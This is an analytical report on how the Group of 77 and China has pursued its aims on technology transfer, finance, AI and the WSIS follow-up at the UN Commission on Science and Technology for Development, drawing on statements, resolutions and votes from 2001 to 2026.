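# The Group of 77 and China at the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development

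## What are the Group and the Commission, and how does one act in the other?

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Its members agree on positions and then negotiate jointly on trade, finance, technology and development. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD, or the Commission) is a much smaller body that meets for a week each spring in Geneva. Its member states draft two resolutions a year, one on science and technology and one on the information society, and send them to the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) for adoption. The Commission's priority theme was artificial intelligence in 2026 and will be data governance in 2027.

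### The Group and its Geneva chapter

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first session of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD, now called UN Trade and Development). The Group says it now has 134 members and has kept its original name for its historic significance. UNCTAD's *From Cambodia to Peru* (2025) gives 135, probably because it counts China. The Chinese government supports the Group but does not consider itself a member, so joint statements go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China".

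The Group works through chapters in the cities where UN bodies sit, including New York, Geneva, Nairobi, Paris, Rome and Vienna. Each chapter has a chair, who serves for a year as its spokesman, and the post rotates between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The New York chair speaks for the Group in the General Assembly and at ECOSOC meetings there. The Geneva chair deals mostly with UNCTAD. The Group of 77's *Chairperson, Geneva Chapter* page lists an office and an e-mail address at UNCTAD.

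Cambodia took over the Geneva chair from Tanzania in January 2024, according to UNCTAD, and handed it to Peru a year later. Kenya succeeded Peru on 15 January 2026 at a ceremony that China's ambassador attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Attends the Chairmanship handover ceremony of G77 and China* (2026). In each of those years, the New York chair came from a different region than the Geneva chair.

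| Year | Geneva chair | New York chair | The Commission's priority themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cambodia | Uganda | Data for development; international cooperation on science, technology and innovation |
| 2025 | Peru | Iraq | Diversifying economies in a world of accelerated digitalization; technology foresight and technology assessment |
| 2026 | Kenya | Uruguay | Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence |

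The two chairs are easy to confuse because both speak for the same states, often on the same subjects. In March 2026, for example, Uruguay delivered a statement on science and technology for the Group of 77 (2026) at a briefing in New York. The statement is good evidence of the Group's views, but Uruguay was not addressing the Commission.

In *The 60th Anniversary Commemorative Dossier*, Kong (2024), a Cambodian diplomat who coordinated the Geneva chapter at expert level, describes in some detail how the chapter produces a common text. For the Group's sixtieth anniversary, a drafting team from across the membership was to write a joint statement, which the ambassadors would then endorse. Regional coordinators had priority over individual members in the speaking order. The statement was meant for UNCTAD's next ministerial conference, so the dossier is more useful for understanding the chapter's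 methods than its aims at the Commission.

### The Commission, its members and its year

The General Assembly created the Commission in 1992 as a subsidiary body of ECOSOC. UNCTAD has hosted its secretariat since 1993, as UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session* (2026) notes. UNCTAD staff present the background reports, which carry the UN Secretary-General's name, and write up the discussions. They do not direct the Commission, which answers to ECOSOC. The Commission is separate from UNCTAD's governing body, the Trade and Development Board, which also meets in Geneva.

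ECOSOC elects 43 states to the Commission for four-year terms. Africa has 11 seats, Asia-Pacific 9, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, Eastern Europe 5, and Western Europe and other states 10. The Group itself has no seat.

At least 17 of the Commission's 43 members belong to the Group of 77 and China. This minimum comes from the Commission's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), which lists speakers from member states as "representatives" and those from other states as "observers". The members that spoke or held office that year included China and sixteen states in the Group: Algeria, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, the Gambia, Guatemala, India, Indonesia, Iran, Oman, Paraguay, Tanzania and Zambia. The count omits members that did neither. The three regions from which the Group draws nearly all its members hold 28 seats, but some states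 in those regions, such as Japan, do not belong to it. The total is therefore probably between 17 and 28, and 22 would be a majority.

Kenya, the Group's Geneva chair, was not a member of the Commission in 2026 and spoke as an observer. Observer status would not have stopped it from speaking for the Group, since Italy, also an observer, delivered the European Union's joint statement.

The Commission's year begins when delegates at the closing plenary choose the next priority theme. An inter-sessional panel then meets between sessions. The events site Swiss Congress says it brings together governments, experts and civil society to analyse the priority themes and offer policy recommendations. The annual session follows in April. In 2026 it ran from 20 to 24 April and drew over 700 registered participants from 95 countries, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's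 *Statement by the Chair of the 29th session of the CSTD* (2026). Ministers opened with a round table, panels on AI and the information society followed, and the resolutions came on the last day. The chair then reported to a UN science and technology forum in New York in May and to ECOSOC in July.

The Commission's chair also rotates among regions. Zhang Xian of China held it for the 2026 session, and Ivars Pundurs of Latvia holds it for 2027. Zhang's speeches in New York were reports on behalf of the whole Commission, not statements of Chinese or Group positions.

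### The World Summit and the Global Digital Compact

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments committed to a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society" and agreed on action lines, which are broad fields of work such as infrastructure, skills and access to information. In March 2006 the General Assembly asked ECOSOC to oversee the follow-up across the UN system. ECOSOC gave much of this work to the Commission in resolution 2006/46 of 28 July 2006, and the Commission now helps it review and assess progress each year. Member states reaffirmed that role in a draft resolution in the Commission's *Report on the twenty-eighth session* (2025). The General Assembly holds a larger review every ten years and completed the latest, known as WSIS+20, on 17 December 2025.

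UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. Its five objectives cover digital divides, the digital economy, a safe and open online space, data governance and the governance of AI. The Compact also gave the Commission the new job of setting up a working group on data governance. Much of the Compact overlaps with WSIS, and governments have since worried about paying for two sets of meetings on the same problems. In 2025 the Commission called for the Compact's commitments to be built into the existing WSIS structure, and in April 2026 it held a consultation on UN agencies' road map for doing so.

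### How a Group demand becomes a resolution

To get a sentence on technology transfer into the Commission's text, the Group's members first have to agree on the wording in the Geneva chapter, under that year's chair. Diplomats then take it into informal consultations among the Commission's member states, where most of the bargaining happens. Two of the Commission's vice-chairs facilitate the talks on each resolution. In 2026 Brazil and Switzerland did so for the WSIS text, and the Gambia and Estonia for the text on science and technology. Each pair consisted of a Group member and a European state outside the Group. Facilitators have to find wording that everybody can accept, so Brazil's role does not show that the Group got its way.

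The Commission took up both drafts at its closing plenary on 24 April 2026. Before adoption, delegations could put on record any paragraph they did not accept. The Commission then adopted the drafts and recommended them to ECOSOC.

At that point the texts were still drafts. They become UN resolutions only when ECOSOC adopts them, usually in July, and a state that lost an argument in Geneva can reopen it at ECOSOC or call for a vote. In 2025 the Commission's session ended on 11 April, and ECOSOC adopted that year's WSIS resolution on 29 July. In 2026 the Commission's chair, Xian Zhang, presented the outcomes to ECOSOC in New York on 21 July (Zhang, 2026, *Briefing by Mr. Xian Zhang*). The Group has a different chair in New York than in Geneva. Kenya spoke for it at the April stage and Uruguay at the July stage, and the two missions have to take the same position.

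Most of these resolutions go no further than ECOSOC, but the WSIS+20 review did. Participants at the 2025 session agreed to send their conclusions and a secretariat report through ECOSOC to the General Assembly, where governments negotiated their own text. In April 2026 the Commission urged full implementation of the Assembly's decisions. The working group on data governance is also due to report to the Assembly.

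From 2028 the Commission will review the wording of its WSIS resolution every second year instead of every year, unless members agree otherwise. It will still assess progress annually, but the Group will have half as many regular chances to change the text.

### How to recognise a Group position

The clearest evidence that the Group is acting in the Commission is a statement that the chair delivers "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China". An amendment in the Group's name would also count, as would a joint explanation of vote or position, in which delegations state how they read a text or why they object to it. A speech by Cuba or India shows only what that country wants, even if it closely matches the Group's language elsewhere.

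Little evidence meets this standard. The Geneva chapter's online archive holds at least one joint statement to the Commission, dating from 2001. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Jorge Iván Mora Godoy*, Mora Godoy (2001), the Cuban ambassador, spoke for the Group at the fifth session and complained that technology had "very low priority in the United Nations system". He asked for a working group to strengthen the Commission, the transfer of technology to developing countries on preferential terms, and the possibility of yearly sessions. At the time, the Commission met every two years. It now meets annually, though the statement alone does not show that the Group's request caused the change.

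Later in the archive, the Group of 77 lists ten Geneva statements for 2018 and ten for 2023. Nearly all were to UNCTAD bodies, and none was to the Commission. They include a June 2023 statement to the Trade and Development Board on UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report*. The pattern was similar in 2025, when the Geneva chapter addressed the Board in February, in the Group of 77's *Statement of the G77 and China at the 77th Executive Session* (2025), and again in June. On 28 April, seventeen days after the Commission's session closed, the Group of 77 (2025) made an opening statement to the Trade and Development Commission, a separate UNCTAD body.

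The Commission's records make it look unlikely, though still possible, that the Group spoke there in 2026 without leaving a text in its own archive. In the official report for that year, Italy speaks for the European Union and nobody speaks for the Group. The same is true of the machine-made transcript of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026), in which every government that took the floor was European. When the Group does speak in a UN meeting in Geneva, the minutes can show it. For example, a report of the Trade and Development Board records Cambodia "speaking on behalf of the Group of 77 and China".

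UNCTAD's document lists are harder to interpret. One run of entries dated 21 April 2026 includes statements by the Caribbean Community, the least developed countries, the small island developing states and several individual countries, but none by the Group. The three bloc statements have no agenda item and may come from another UNCTAD meeting held that day. If they were made at the Commission's session, its official list of speakers left out three blocs, and the Group's absence from that list would be weaker evidence that it did not speak.

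The record for 2025 is vaguer. UNCTAD's *Summary of the discussions* (2025) names many countries but attributes no view to the Group. It attributes to "several delegates" or "some participants" many of the more political points, including a proposal that the Commission become the forum for key intergovernmental decisions on data governance and AI. The Group may have raised some of these points, but the summary doesn't show whether it did.

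Negotiating proposals are even scarcer, since the official report of the 2026 session lists the facilitators of the informal consultations but not who proposed what. An adopted paragraph that resembles a known Group demand is only weak evidence that the Group put it there, because other states may have wanted it too. Explanations of position are on record, but all those from 2026 came from individual states. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador, all members of the Group, dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gender digital divide that the rest of the Commission accepted. Brazil objected in its own name to the words "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" in passages on technology transfer.

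## What has the Group asked of the Commission on AI and other new technologies?

The Group's only known joint statement to the Commission dates from June 2001 and does not mention AI. The Group has made its demands on AI elsewhere, at UNCTAD's Trade and Development Board, a 2023 summit in Havana and a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026. These demands show what the Group wants, but are not evidence that it has asked the Commission for it.

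Individual members have been more vocal than the Group. When the Commission discussed AI on 20 April 2026, twelve countries spoke, and nine of them were Group members or China. Kenya, the Group's Geneva chair, was among the nine, but the Commission did not record it as speaking for the Group.

### The 2001 requests

In 2001 the Group worried mainly that the technology gap was widening the income gap. Mora Godoy told the Commission that both gaps would probably grow if developing countries could not take part in new knowledge-based industries. He also complained that the UN had lost influence over technology since 1979, when a conference in Vienna gave it a mandate in the field.

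The Group wanted a working group to strengthen the Commission. It also asked the Commission to propose ways to make TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, serve development. One possibility was a code of conduct for all countries to help transfer technology from developed to developing countries "on concessional and preferential terms". The Group wanted the Commission to act on this at the same session.

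It also suggested an international mechanism for research on problems that matter to developing countries, especially in health and agriculture. Scientists would do the work in developing countries, and the results would stay in the public domain. To pay for its own activities, the Commission was to look for money outside the UN's regular budget.

Access to technology, money and local research are still among the Group's main demands. The 2001 statement does not cover the ethics or risks of new technologies, which the Group took up later in a different body.

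### The 2021 response to UNCTAD's report

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2021* dealt with frontier technologies, UNCTAD's term for new and fast-changing technologies such as AI. Nasir Ahmad Andisha, Afghanistan's ambassador and chair of the Geneva chapter, gave the Group's response on 23 June 2021 (Andisha, 2021, *Statement by His Excellency Mr. Nasir Ahmad Andisha*). He spoke at UNCTAD's Trade and Development Board, not at the Commission.

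The report included an index that ranked countries by how ready they were to use frontier technologies. North America and Europe ranked highest and developing countries lowest, but many developing countries did better than their income per head would predict. Andisha took this as evidence that good policy makes a difference. The Group saw the index as "a potentially useful tool" for deciding where to invest in people and firms, and he did not object to the ranking.

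Andisha supported all four of the report's main recommendations: stronger national innovation systems, closer links between technology policy and industrial policy, better digital skills, and internet access for everyone. He also asked that donors pay for more of UNCTAD's work on innovation systems.

### The Havana Declaration and AI

Heads of state and government from the Group met in Havana in September 2023 to discuss science and technology. Paragraph 31 of their *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023) calls for conditions that ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". The Cuban news agency Prensa Latina reported this clause correctly, but *Havana declaration*, a summary by the digital policy site Digital Watch, wrongly reported that the text did not refer to AI.

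Still, the 47-paragraph declaration mentions AI only at the end of one sentence, which is mostly about connectivity. Digital Watch is right in its broader observation that the Group gave AI little attention when much of the world was talking about it.

Cuba brought the declaration to the Commission the following spring. In *The role of science, technology, and innovation in reinforcing the 2030 Agenda*, González Vidal (2024), Cuba's first vice-minister of communications, asked the secretariat to make it an official document of the April 2024 session and to put it on the Commission's website. UNCTAD's website carries the declaration together with his speech. His request is the closest known link between the Group's position on AI and the Commission, but he was speaking for Cuba. Cuba no longer chaired the Group in New York, and Cambodia chaired it in Geneva.

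### What the Group wants, and from whom

**Technology transfer.** Developing countries often can't obtain or afford technologies that foreign companies own. In Havana the Group's leaders rejected "technological monopolies" and opposed any restriction on developing countries' access to information technology and equipment. They also wanted governments to consider an international framework that would give developing countries "preferential access" to advanced technologies. On intellectual property they were more cautious than the Group had been in 2001. They called for the use of existing flexibilities in international law and did not mention a code of conduct.

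The Group looks mainly to developed countries for money. In Havana, it urged them to provide "new, additional, and predictable resources" and to meet their existing aid commitments. "Additional" matters because a donor could otherwise pay for a technology programme by cutting a health programme.

**Capacity-building.** A country benefits little from buying technology if it lacks the people to run it. Andisha said that countries needed skills at every level, from using new applications to the programming required to adapt imported technologies and create new ones. The Havana declaration calls on developing countries to invest more in research and deal with the loss of trained specialists to richer countries, and on UN agencies and international financial institutions to help them build national innovation systems.

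**Policy space** is a state's freedom to choose its own rules and development policies. In February 2023 the Group of 77 told the Trade and Development Board that it wanted new sources of finance and "more policy space in which to use them". It was partly worried about trade agreements, arguing that developing countries did not yet have the capacity to take on binding multilateral commitments on the digital economy and data governance. It saw some promise in lighter regional agreements that would leave them more freedom.

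UNCTAD's 2021 report compared 167 ethical frameworks and regulations on AI and found that they did not fit together well. The Group wanted developing countries to take part in any effort by governments to make them more consistent. Andisha called the UN "the natural forum" for the discussion and asked for UNCTAD to have an active role, but he did not mention the Commission.

### What the 2025 and 2026 resolutions contain

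The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the Commission's 2025 draft on science and technology as *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2025) on 29 July 2025. It adopted the next year's draft as *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2026) on 21 July 2026.

Both are weakly worded. Each has a preamble setting out background and principles, followed by recommendations. The recommendations to governments begin by encouraging them "to consider taking the following actions", so even a clause that closely matches a Group demand does not oblige governments to act.

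| Demand | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | Support for transfer "on mutually agreed terms and conditions" | The same condition, with a new reference in the preamble to national circumstances and levels of development |
| Finance | A recommendation that the Commission scale up support and explore new forms of financing | A recommendation that governments scale up support and that the Commission promote new forms of financing |
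| Capacity-building | Many clauses, none specifically on AI | Many clauses, with AI in the preamble |
| Policy space | No use of the term | No use of the term |
| A voice in rule-making | A suggestion that governments consider "an inclusive global discourse" on technological change | The same suggestion, with a reference in the preamble to the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI governance |

In the 2025 text, AI appears only in the title of an UNCTAD report. The 2026 preamble stresses "ethical, safe and inclusive" AI and the need for cooperation and capacity-building so that all countries, "particularly developing countries", can use AI for sustainable development. It also mentions AI's effect on the environment.

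The recommendations changed far less. AI appears in them once, in the name of a panel to which the Commission's Gender Advisory Board had contributed. Although the session was devoted to AI, its science and technology resolution made no recommendation specifically on AI. The more practical language, on access to open models, training data and computing power, went into that year's WSIS resolution.

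Zhang (2026), in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, described the result more strongly, telling ECOSOC that the Commission wanted AI governance tied to capacity-building and to fair access to digital infrastructure. That is close to the Group's position, but it is the chair's account of the discussion, and the science and technology resolution contains no such statement.

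Both texts recommend policies that use frontier technologies to diversify economies, with "equitable international cooperation" to help countries keep up. In 2026 the Commission added a phrase on ethical and responsible use.

The finance clause moved closer to the Group's position between 2025 and 2026. "Means of implementation" is the UN's term for the money, technology and training needed to carry out an agreement. In 2025 the Commission encouraged itself to scale these up for developing countries, although it has no development budget. In 2026 it addressed the same words to governments, which have money. Neither text includes an amount or the Havana phrase "new, additional, and predictable resources".

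Both texts also recommend that UNCTAD actively seek funding for more reviews of countries' technology policies. The Group had made a similar request in 2021, but to donors instead of UNCTAD.

Intellectual property, the subject of the Group's most specific request in 2001, is missing from both.

Some of the Commission's wording can be traced to the Havana declaration, which calls for "an open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment for scientific and technological development". Its signatories also agreed to declare 16 September the Day of Science, Technology and Innovation in the South. In January 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on such a day, using nearly the same phrase about the environment. The Commission cited that resolution in 2025 and recommended that governments foster such an environment. In 2026 it dropped the citation but kept the recommendation and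 added "development-oriented".

This is better evidence of the Group's influence than a general resemblance would be, because the wording passed through a text that the Commission named. But the wording reached the Commission by way of New York, which does not show who proposed it in Geneva. Another passage, on countries' unequal capacity to produce scientific knowledge, is almost identical in the declaration and both resolutions. The declaration could have borrowed it from the resolutions, the resolutions could have borrowed it from the declaration, or all three could have taken it from an older UN text.

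### Votes and objections

The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development reported that it adopted the 2025 science and technology text by 33 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. The official report does not list the other votes by country. Eastern Europe and the Western group together hold 15 seats, including the United States' seat, so they could have cast at most 14 of the votes in favour. At least 19 must have come from the Group's three main regions.

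The United States gave one explanation for its votes against this text and the WSIS text. The Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance* quotes the main objections:

- On development, the United States would "no longer affirm the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development" as a matter of course. It considered programmes of this kind "inconsistent with state sovereignty".
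- On climate, it wanted the WSIS process to concentrate on "its actual goal" of using digital technologies to bring prosperity.
- On gender, it supported women's rights but could not endorse diversity policies that "stigmatize or demean people because of their race or sex".

None of these objections is about AI, technology transfer or finance, but they affect the Group indirectly because it bases much of its case for all three on the 2030 Agenda. The official report records no reply from the Group.

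In 2026 the Commission adopted the science and technology text with no recorded vote. The text still refers to the 2030 Agenda, climate change and gender, all of which the United States had objected to. The United States made a general statement on the WSIS draft, but the official report doesn't list it among the speakers on the science and technology text. The Group is not entirely united on the 2030 Agenda either. Paraguay, a member, recorded its own position on two WSIS paragraphs that refer to the Agenda.

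Brazil made the only reservation on the 2026 science and technology text, and no other member of the Group joined it. The reservation covered three passages and objected to "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" technology transfer. Under "mutually agreed" terms, the owner of a technology has to accept the price and conditions, so a developing country gets no preference unless the owner offers one. Such terms are hard to reconcile with the "concessional and preferential terms" that the Group wanted in 2001. The word "voluntary" does not appear in any of the three passages as adopted. Negotiators may have removed it, or Brazil may have been stating a general position.

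### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a forum for all UN member states. The Dialogue came out of negotiations in New York, and although its first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Uruguay, which chaired the Group in New York, spoke for the Group.

The Group of 77 asked there for several things that do not appear in its one known statement to the Commission. It wanted AI capacity-building to become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation", with support for universities, regulators and public administrations as well as training courses. It also wanted ways to finance this work, and help with gaps in computing capacity, data and energy. It asked that the process keep states at its centre and respect their policy space.

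Much of this extends the 2001 requests to a new technology, but the Group asked for less in some respects. It called for technology transfer without specifying preferential terms, and it did not raise intellectual property. For funding, it asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", a weaker demand than the Havana declaration's call for new and additional resources. The UN Secretary-General had already written a report on voluntary options, so the Group may simply have been working with the proposal already under discussion.

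The Group said a successful Dialogue would become "the principal United Nations platform" for bringing together evidence, policy and practical work on AI and development. The Group named the UN Development Programme, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union as sources of expertise. It did not mention UNCTAD or the Commission, which had held its own session on AI less than three months earlier.

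## What role does the Group want for the Commission in the WSIS follow-up?

The Group wants governments to take decisions on digital cooperation in the Commission, which currently reviews progress and drafts resolutions for ECOSOC. The clearest evidence is one amendment that the Group, with Iraq speaking for it, proposed in New York during the 2025 WSIS+20 review. The Group is not known to have asked the Commission itself for this role. The Commission was still a reviewing body when the review ended.

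The amendment grew out of an older dispute. Since 2005, many developing countries have wanted a UN forum where governments can decide internet policy as equals, and the Commission has twice hosted talks on how to create one.

### Enhanced cooperation

When WSIS began, a Californian non-profit called ICANN coordinated the internet's domain names under agreements with the US government. Many developing countries objected to one government having special authority over a system they all used. Most Western governments, along with companies and engineers, thought the internet worked well because governments did not run it. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* (2026) describes "intense arguments" on the subject at both summit meetings, as remembered by the lead writer of the Commission's twenty-year review.

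The Tunis Agenda of 2005 was a compromise. Paragraph 68 recognised that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance. Paragraph 69 called for "enhanced cooperation" to let governments deal with internet public policy "on an equal footing", but not with day-to-day technical work that did not affect it. The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss policy without taking decisions.

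Governments have disagreed ever since about what enhanced cooperation requires. Some want a new UN mechanism in which states would set policy, while others think enhanced cooperation already happens in existing organisations.

At the General Assembly's request, the Commission's chair set up two working groups on the question, one in 2013 and another after the ten-year review of WSIS in December 2015. In October 2013 Fiji spoke for the Group of 77 in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development issues. Fiji stressed the equal role of governments under paragraph 68 but did not mention the working group.

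A year later, Bolivia told the same committee that the Group of 77 expected the working group's input "without delay by June 2015", in time for the ten-year review. The recommendations were also supposed to address human rights, including privacy.

However, the Group did not want the Commission to control that review. Bolivia said the review was "not predicated on the input of the CSTD alone" and that submissions from states came first. It described the Assembly as "a multilateral body and not a multistakeholder body", meaning that governments alone should decide there. So in 2014 the Group wanted the Commission to supply recommendations and the Assembly to act on them. One likely reason is that nearly every member of the Group has a vote in the Assembly, while most have no seat on the Commission.

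Neither working group agreed on recommendations, because members could not settle whether governments needed a new mechanism. The United States gave up its special role over domain names in 2016, which removed one grievance but did not settle that question.

The Group's own account is harsher. It wrote in its marked-up copy of the United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025), the first full text of the WSIS+20 outcome, that any progress on enhanced cooperation "has been blocked", but did not say by whom.

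### The Commission's debate in April 2025

In February 2025 the Group of 77 again reaffirmed the Assembly's role in the overall review. Two months later, the Commission devoted a full day to its own twenty-year review in Geneva.

Several delegates wanted the Commission to keep reviewing WSIS every year and to start reviewing the Global Digital Compact. UNCTAD's summary also records a proposal for the Commission to "serve as the intergovernmental forum for key digital policy decisions", including those on data governance and AI. The proposal also called for the Commission to set up mechanisms to close the digital divide.

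UNCTAD did not name the delegates behind this idea, which closely resembles the amendment the Group later proposed in New York. Other participants preferred voluntary arrangements and warned against "overly centralized approaches". One delegation argued that the WSIS review should cover only WSIS, not its links to other processes.

The session's resolution was more cautious than the proposal. *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025), an article by the civil society project CADE, reports that the resolution called for a stronger Commission as an intergovernmental platform for discussions on technology and development. It did not give the Commission the power to decide digital policy.

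The resolution went further on the Compact, recommending that UN agencies build its commitments into their work on the WSIS action lines. It also recommended a joint roadmap from the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which UN agencies coordinate their WSIS work. The agencies were to present the roadmap to the Commission in 2026.

Two other passages matched long-standing positions of the Group. The Commission reaffirmed that developing countries have special funding needs and that donors need to fulfil their aid commitments. It also called on states to refrain from unilateral measures that violate international law and hold back development. The original WSIS documents contain similar wording on both points, so its presence in 2025 is weak evidence of the Group's influence that year.

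CADE reported that the Commission adopted the resolution by 33 votes to 1. The United States voted against it and explained its vote in a statement. It did not call for another vote in July, when ECOSOC adopted the resolution by consensus and without discussion.

### The Group's position in the WSIS+20 review

The Group made a fairly modest start to the review in New York. In March 2025 it welcomed an agreement to reuse the procedures of the ten-year review, which it called a "technical rollover". In May it asked for technology on preferential terms and respect for "digital sovereignty", and said that the outcome should complement the Compact.

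The Group stated its position most fully on 28 July, in *The WSIS+20 Submission, G-77 & China Inputs* (2025). Its undated amendments to the zero draft turned many of the same positions into proposed text.

On finance, the Group complained of a "critical lack" of affordable and predictable public money from developed countries and international financial institutions. It wanted the outcome to report on what had happened under paragraph 23 of the Tunis Agenda, which called for more money for underfunded areas, and paragraph 27, which recommended improvements to existing financing mechanisms. It also wanted the outcome to specify future responsibilities, especially for developed countries.

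The amendments contained a more concrete request that the UN Secretary-General use the Assembly session that began in September 2026 to propose a "dedicated global fund" for developing countries' digital capacities.

**Fidelity to the Tunis Agenda.** In July the G77 said governments must formalise enhanced cooperation and put it into practice. It described this as "structured multistakeholder collaboration", which is rather odd because the Tunis text is mainly about equality between governments. By October its emphasis was back on states. The G77's *General Comments by the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025) called enhanced cooperation "unfinished business" and said that authority over internet policy "rests with States".

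The amendments also went beyond the Tunis Agenda, which provides for enhanced cooperation only on internet issues. One would have let governments use it for "any issue related to digital world", which would presumably include AI and data.

The Group was less consistent about the Internet Governance Forum. Its July submission supported making the forum permanent, but in the amendments it reserved its position on the paragraph that would do so. This did not mean that the Group rejected the paragraph, and it may have wanted something in return.

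The Group wanted the outcome to reaffirm each state's right to make its own digital policies, protect national data and promote content in its own languages. In its copy of the United Nations draft, it put square brackets, which usually mark wording not yet agreed, around a passage rejecting "state-controlled" or fragmented internet architectures.

The Group also objected to unilateral coercive measures, a UN term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority. In October it complained that the zero draft did not reject these measures, although earlier WSIS documents had. It said they affected 76 countries and a third of the world's population.

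The July submission said any engagement with the Global Digital Compact must "reinforce, not replace, the WSIS framework". The Group was worried about new institutions with overlapping mandates and unclear roles. It also wanted to protect WSIS's focus on development and its intergovernmental character.

This was firmer than the Group's language in May, but the idea already had many other supporters. The Commission had backed a similar approach in April with 33 votes.

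### What the Group said about the Commission itself

The July submission does not mention the Commission. It was a reply to a UN questionnaire, and the relevant question listed the action lines, the Internet Governance Forum, the annual WSIS Forum and UNGIS, but not the Commission. In October the Group said only that follow-up should stay within the UN, through "transparent intergovernmental mechanisms".

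The amendments are far more specific, and one proposed paragraph is the Group's most direct known statement on what the Commission should become. Under it, states would expand their dialogue and "take decisions on issues related to digital cooperation" within existing UN bodies, "in particular the CSTD". These decisions could include creating new WSIS action lines.

The amendment is also a change from 2014, when the Group was anxious to keep authority in the General Assembly. It does not explain how decisions by 43 states would bind or represent everybody else. At most 28 members of the Commission can belong to the Group and China, so more than 100 of the Group's 134 members would have had no vote there. Perhaps the Group expected ECOSOC or the Assembly to confirm the decisions, as they now do with resolutions, but that isn't in the text.

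The Group also wanted some of the follow-up to take place outside the Commission. Another amendment proposed a separate mechanism under UN agencies to monitor progress on digital divides and raise money.

The zero draft asked UNGIS to write a joint roadmap and bring it to the Commission in 2026. The Group reserved its position on the paragraph and asked for clarification of "the mandate and function". It had itself asked in July for a "clear implementation roadmap with measurable goals", so it was probably concerned about the authority of UNGIS, whose members are UN agencies and not governments. Elsewhere in the amendments, it asked that the UNGIS chair publish an annual work plan and report to ECOSOC.

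### Resolution 80/173

The General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025, as resolution 80/173.

| What the Group wanted | What the Assembly agreed |
|---|---|
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | No explicit mention |
| A proposal for a global fund | A task force to study gaps in finance and make recommendations |
| Formal arrangements for enhanced cooperation | No new arrangements |
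| Decisions on digital cooperation in the Commission | A reviewing role for the Commission |
| The Compact within the WSIS framework | A joint roadmap from UNGIS |
| Rejection of unilateral coercive measures | A reference that the Group considered too weak |
| The next overall review in 2030 | The next overall review in 2035 |

The Group came closest to getting what it wanted on the Compact. The Assembly kept the WSIS framework and asked the agencies to fit the Compact into it. On most other points, the Group got a weaker version of its request or nothing.

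After the adoption, Iraq said that the Group regretted "the absence of an explicit mention" of common but differentiated responsibilities, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). This principle comes from environmental law and holds that all states share a duty but richer states owe more. Iraq said that leaving it out had weakened the development side of the document and overlooked differences in countries' capacities and resources.

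The principle would have helped the Group argue that richer countries should pay more to close digital divides, but the Group's own proposals had used it differently. The July submission applied it to the contributions of "all stakeholders", which include companies and civil society as well as states. The amendments placed it in the section on the environment, as a reaffirmation of the 1992 Rio Declaration. The December complaint was therefore broader than the wording of those amendments.

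India made the same complaint in its own name, in very similar words, and called the omission "a dangerous precedent".

The Group said it had hoped for a more ambitious text on finance. It welcomed the new task force but wanted concrete recommendations from it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) leads the task force and is due to report to the Commission in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. This gives the Commission a part in the discussion about finance, which has always been one of the Group's main concerns. The UN secretariat estimated that the resolution would cost about $1.4 million, all of it for UN departments.

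The Group also regretted that negotiators had weakened the language on an "intergovernmental segment for dialogue among governments". In its statement, the Group did not mention the Commission, say where this dialogue would take place, or complain about losing the proposal for decisions in the Commission. Either the Group had dropped that proposal before the negotiations ended, or it mattered less than the issues Iraq raised.

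Iraq also complained about the treatment of disinformation and about missing reports on digital divides and on the effects of automation and AI on jobs. It criticised a lack of transparency in the final negotiations and said the Group's presence at the adoption did "not necessarily mean satisfaction" with everything in the text.

Members of the Group differed on how bad the result was. Iran said the outcome treated the Internet Governance Forum as a substitute for enhanced cooperation, which remained "undefined and unimplemented". India welcomed the decision to make the forum permanent but wanted clearer recognition of the primary role of states. Argentina distanced itself from the Compact and the 2030 Agenda altogether.

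The United States did not call a vote but objected to anything that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet". This objection leaves little room for agreement on enhanced cooperation, since the Group's central demand is that governments make international internet policy together.

The Commission will receive a report on WSIS every two years, as IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* notes. The Group's version of the zero draft provided for an annual report on both WSIS and the Compact.

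### The April 2026 session

Four months later, on 24 April 2026, the Commission adopted its own WSIS resolution, based on the Assembly's outcome, with no recorded vote. The United States, which had opposed the previous year's text, made a general statement this time.

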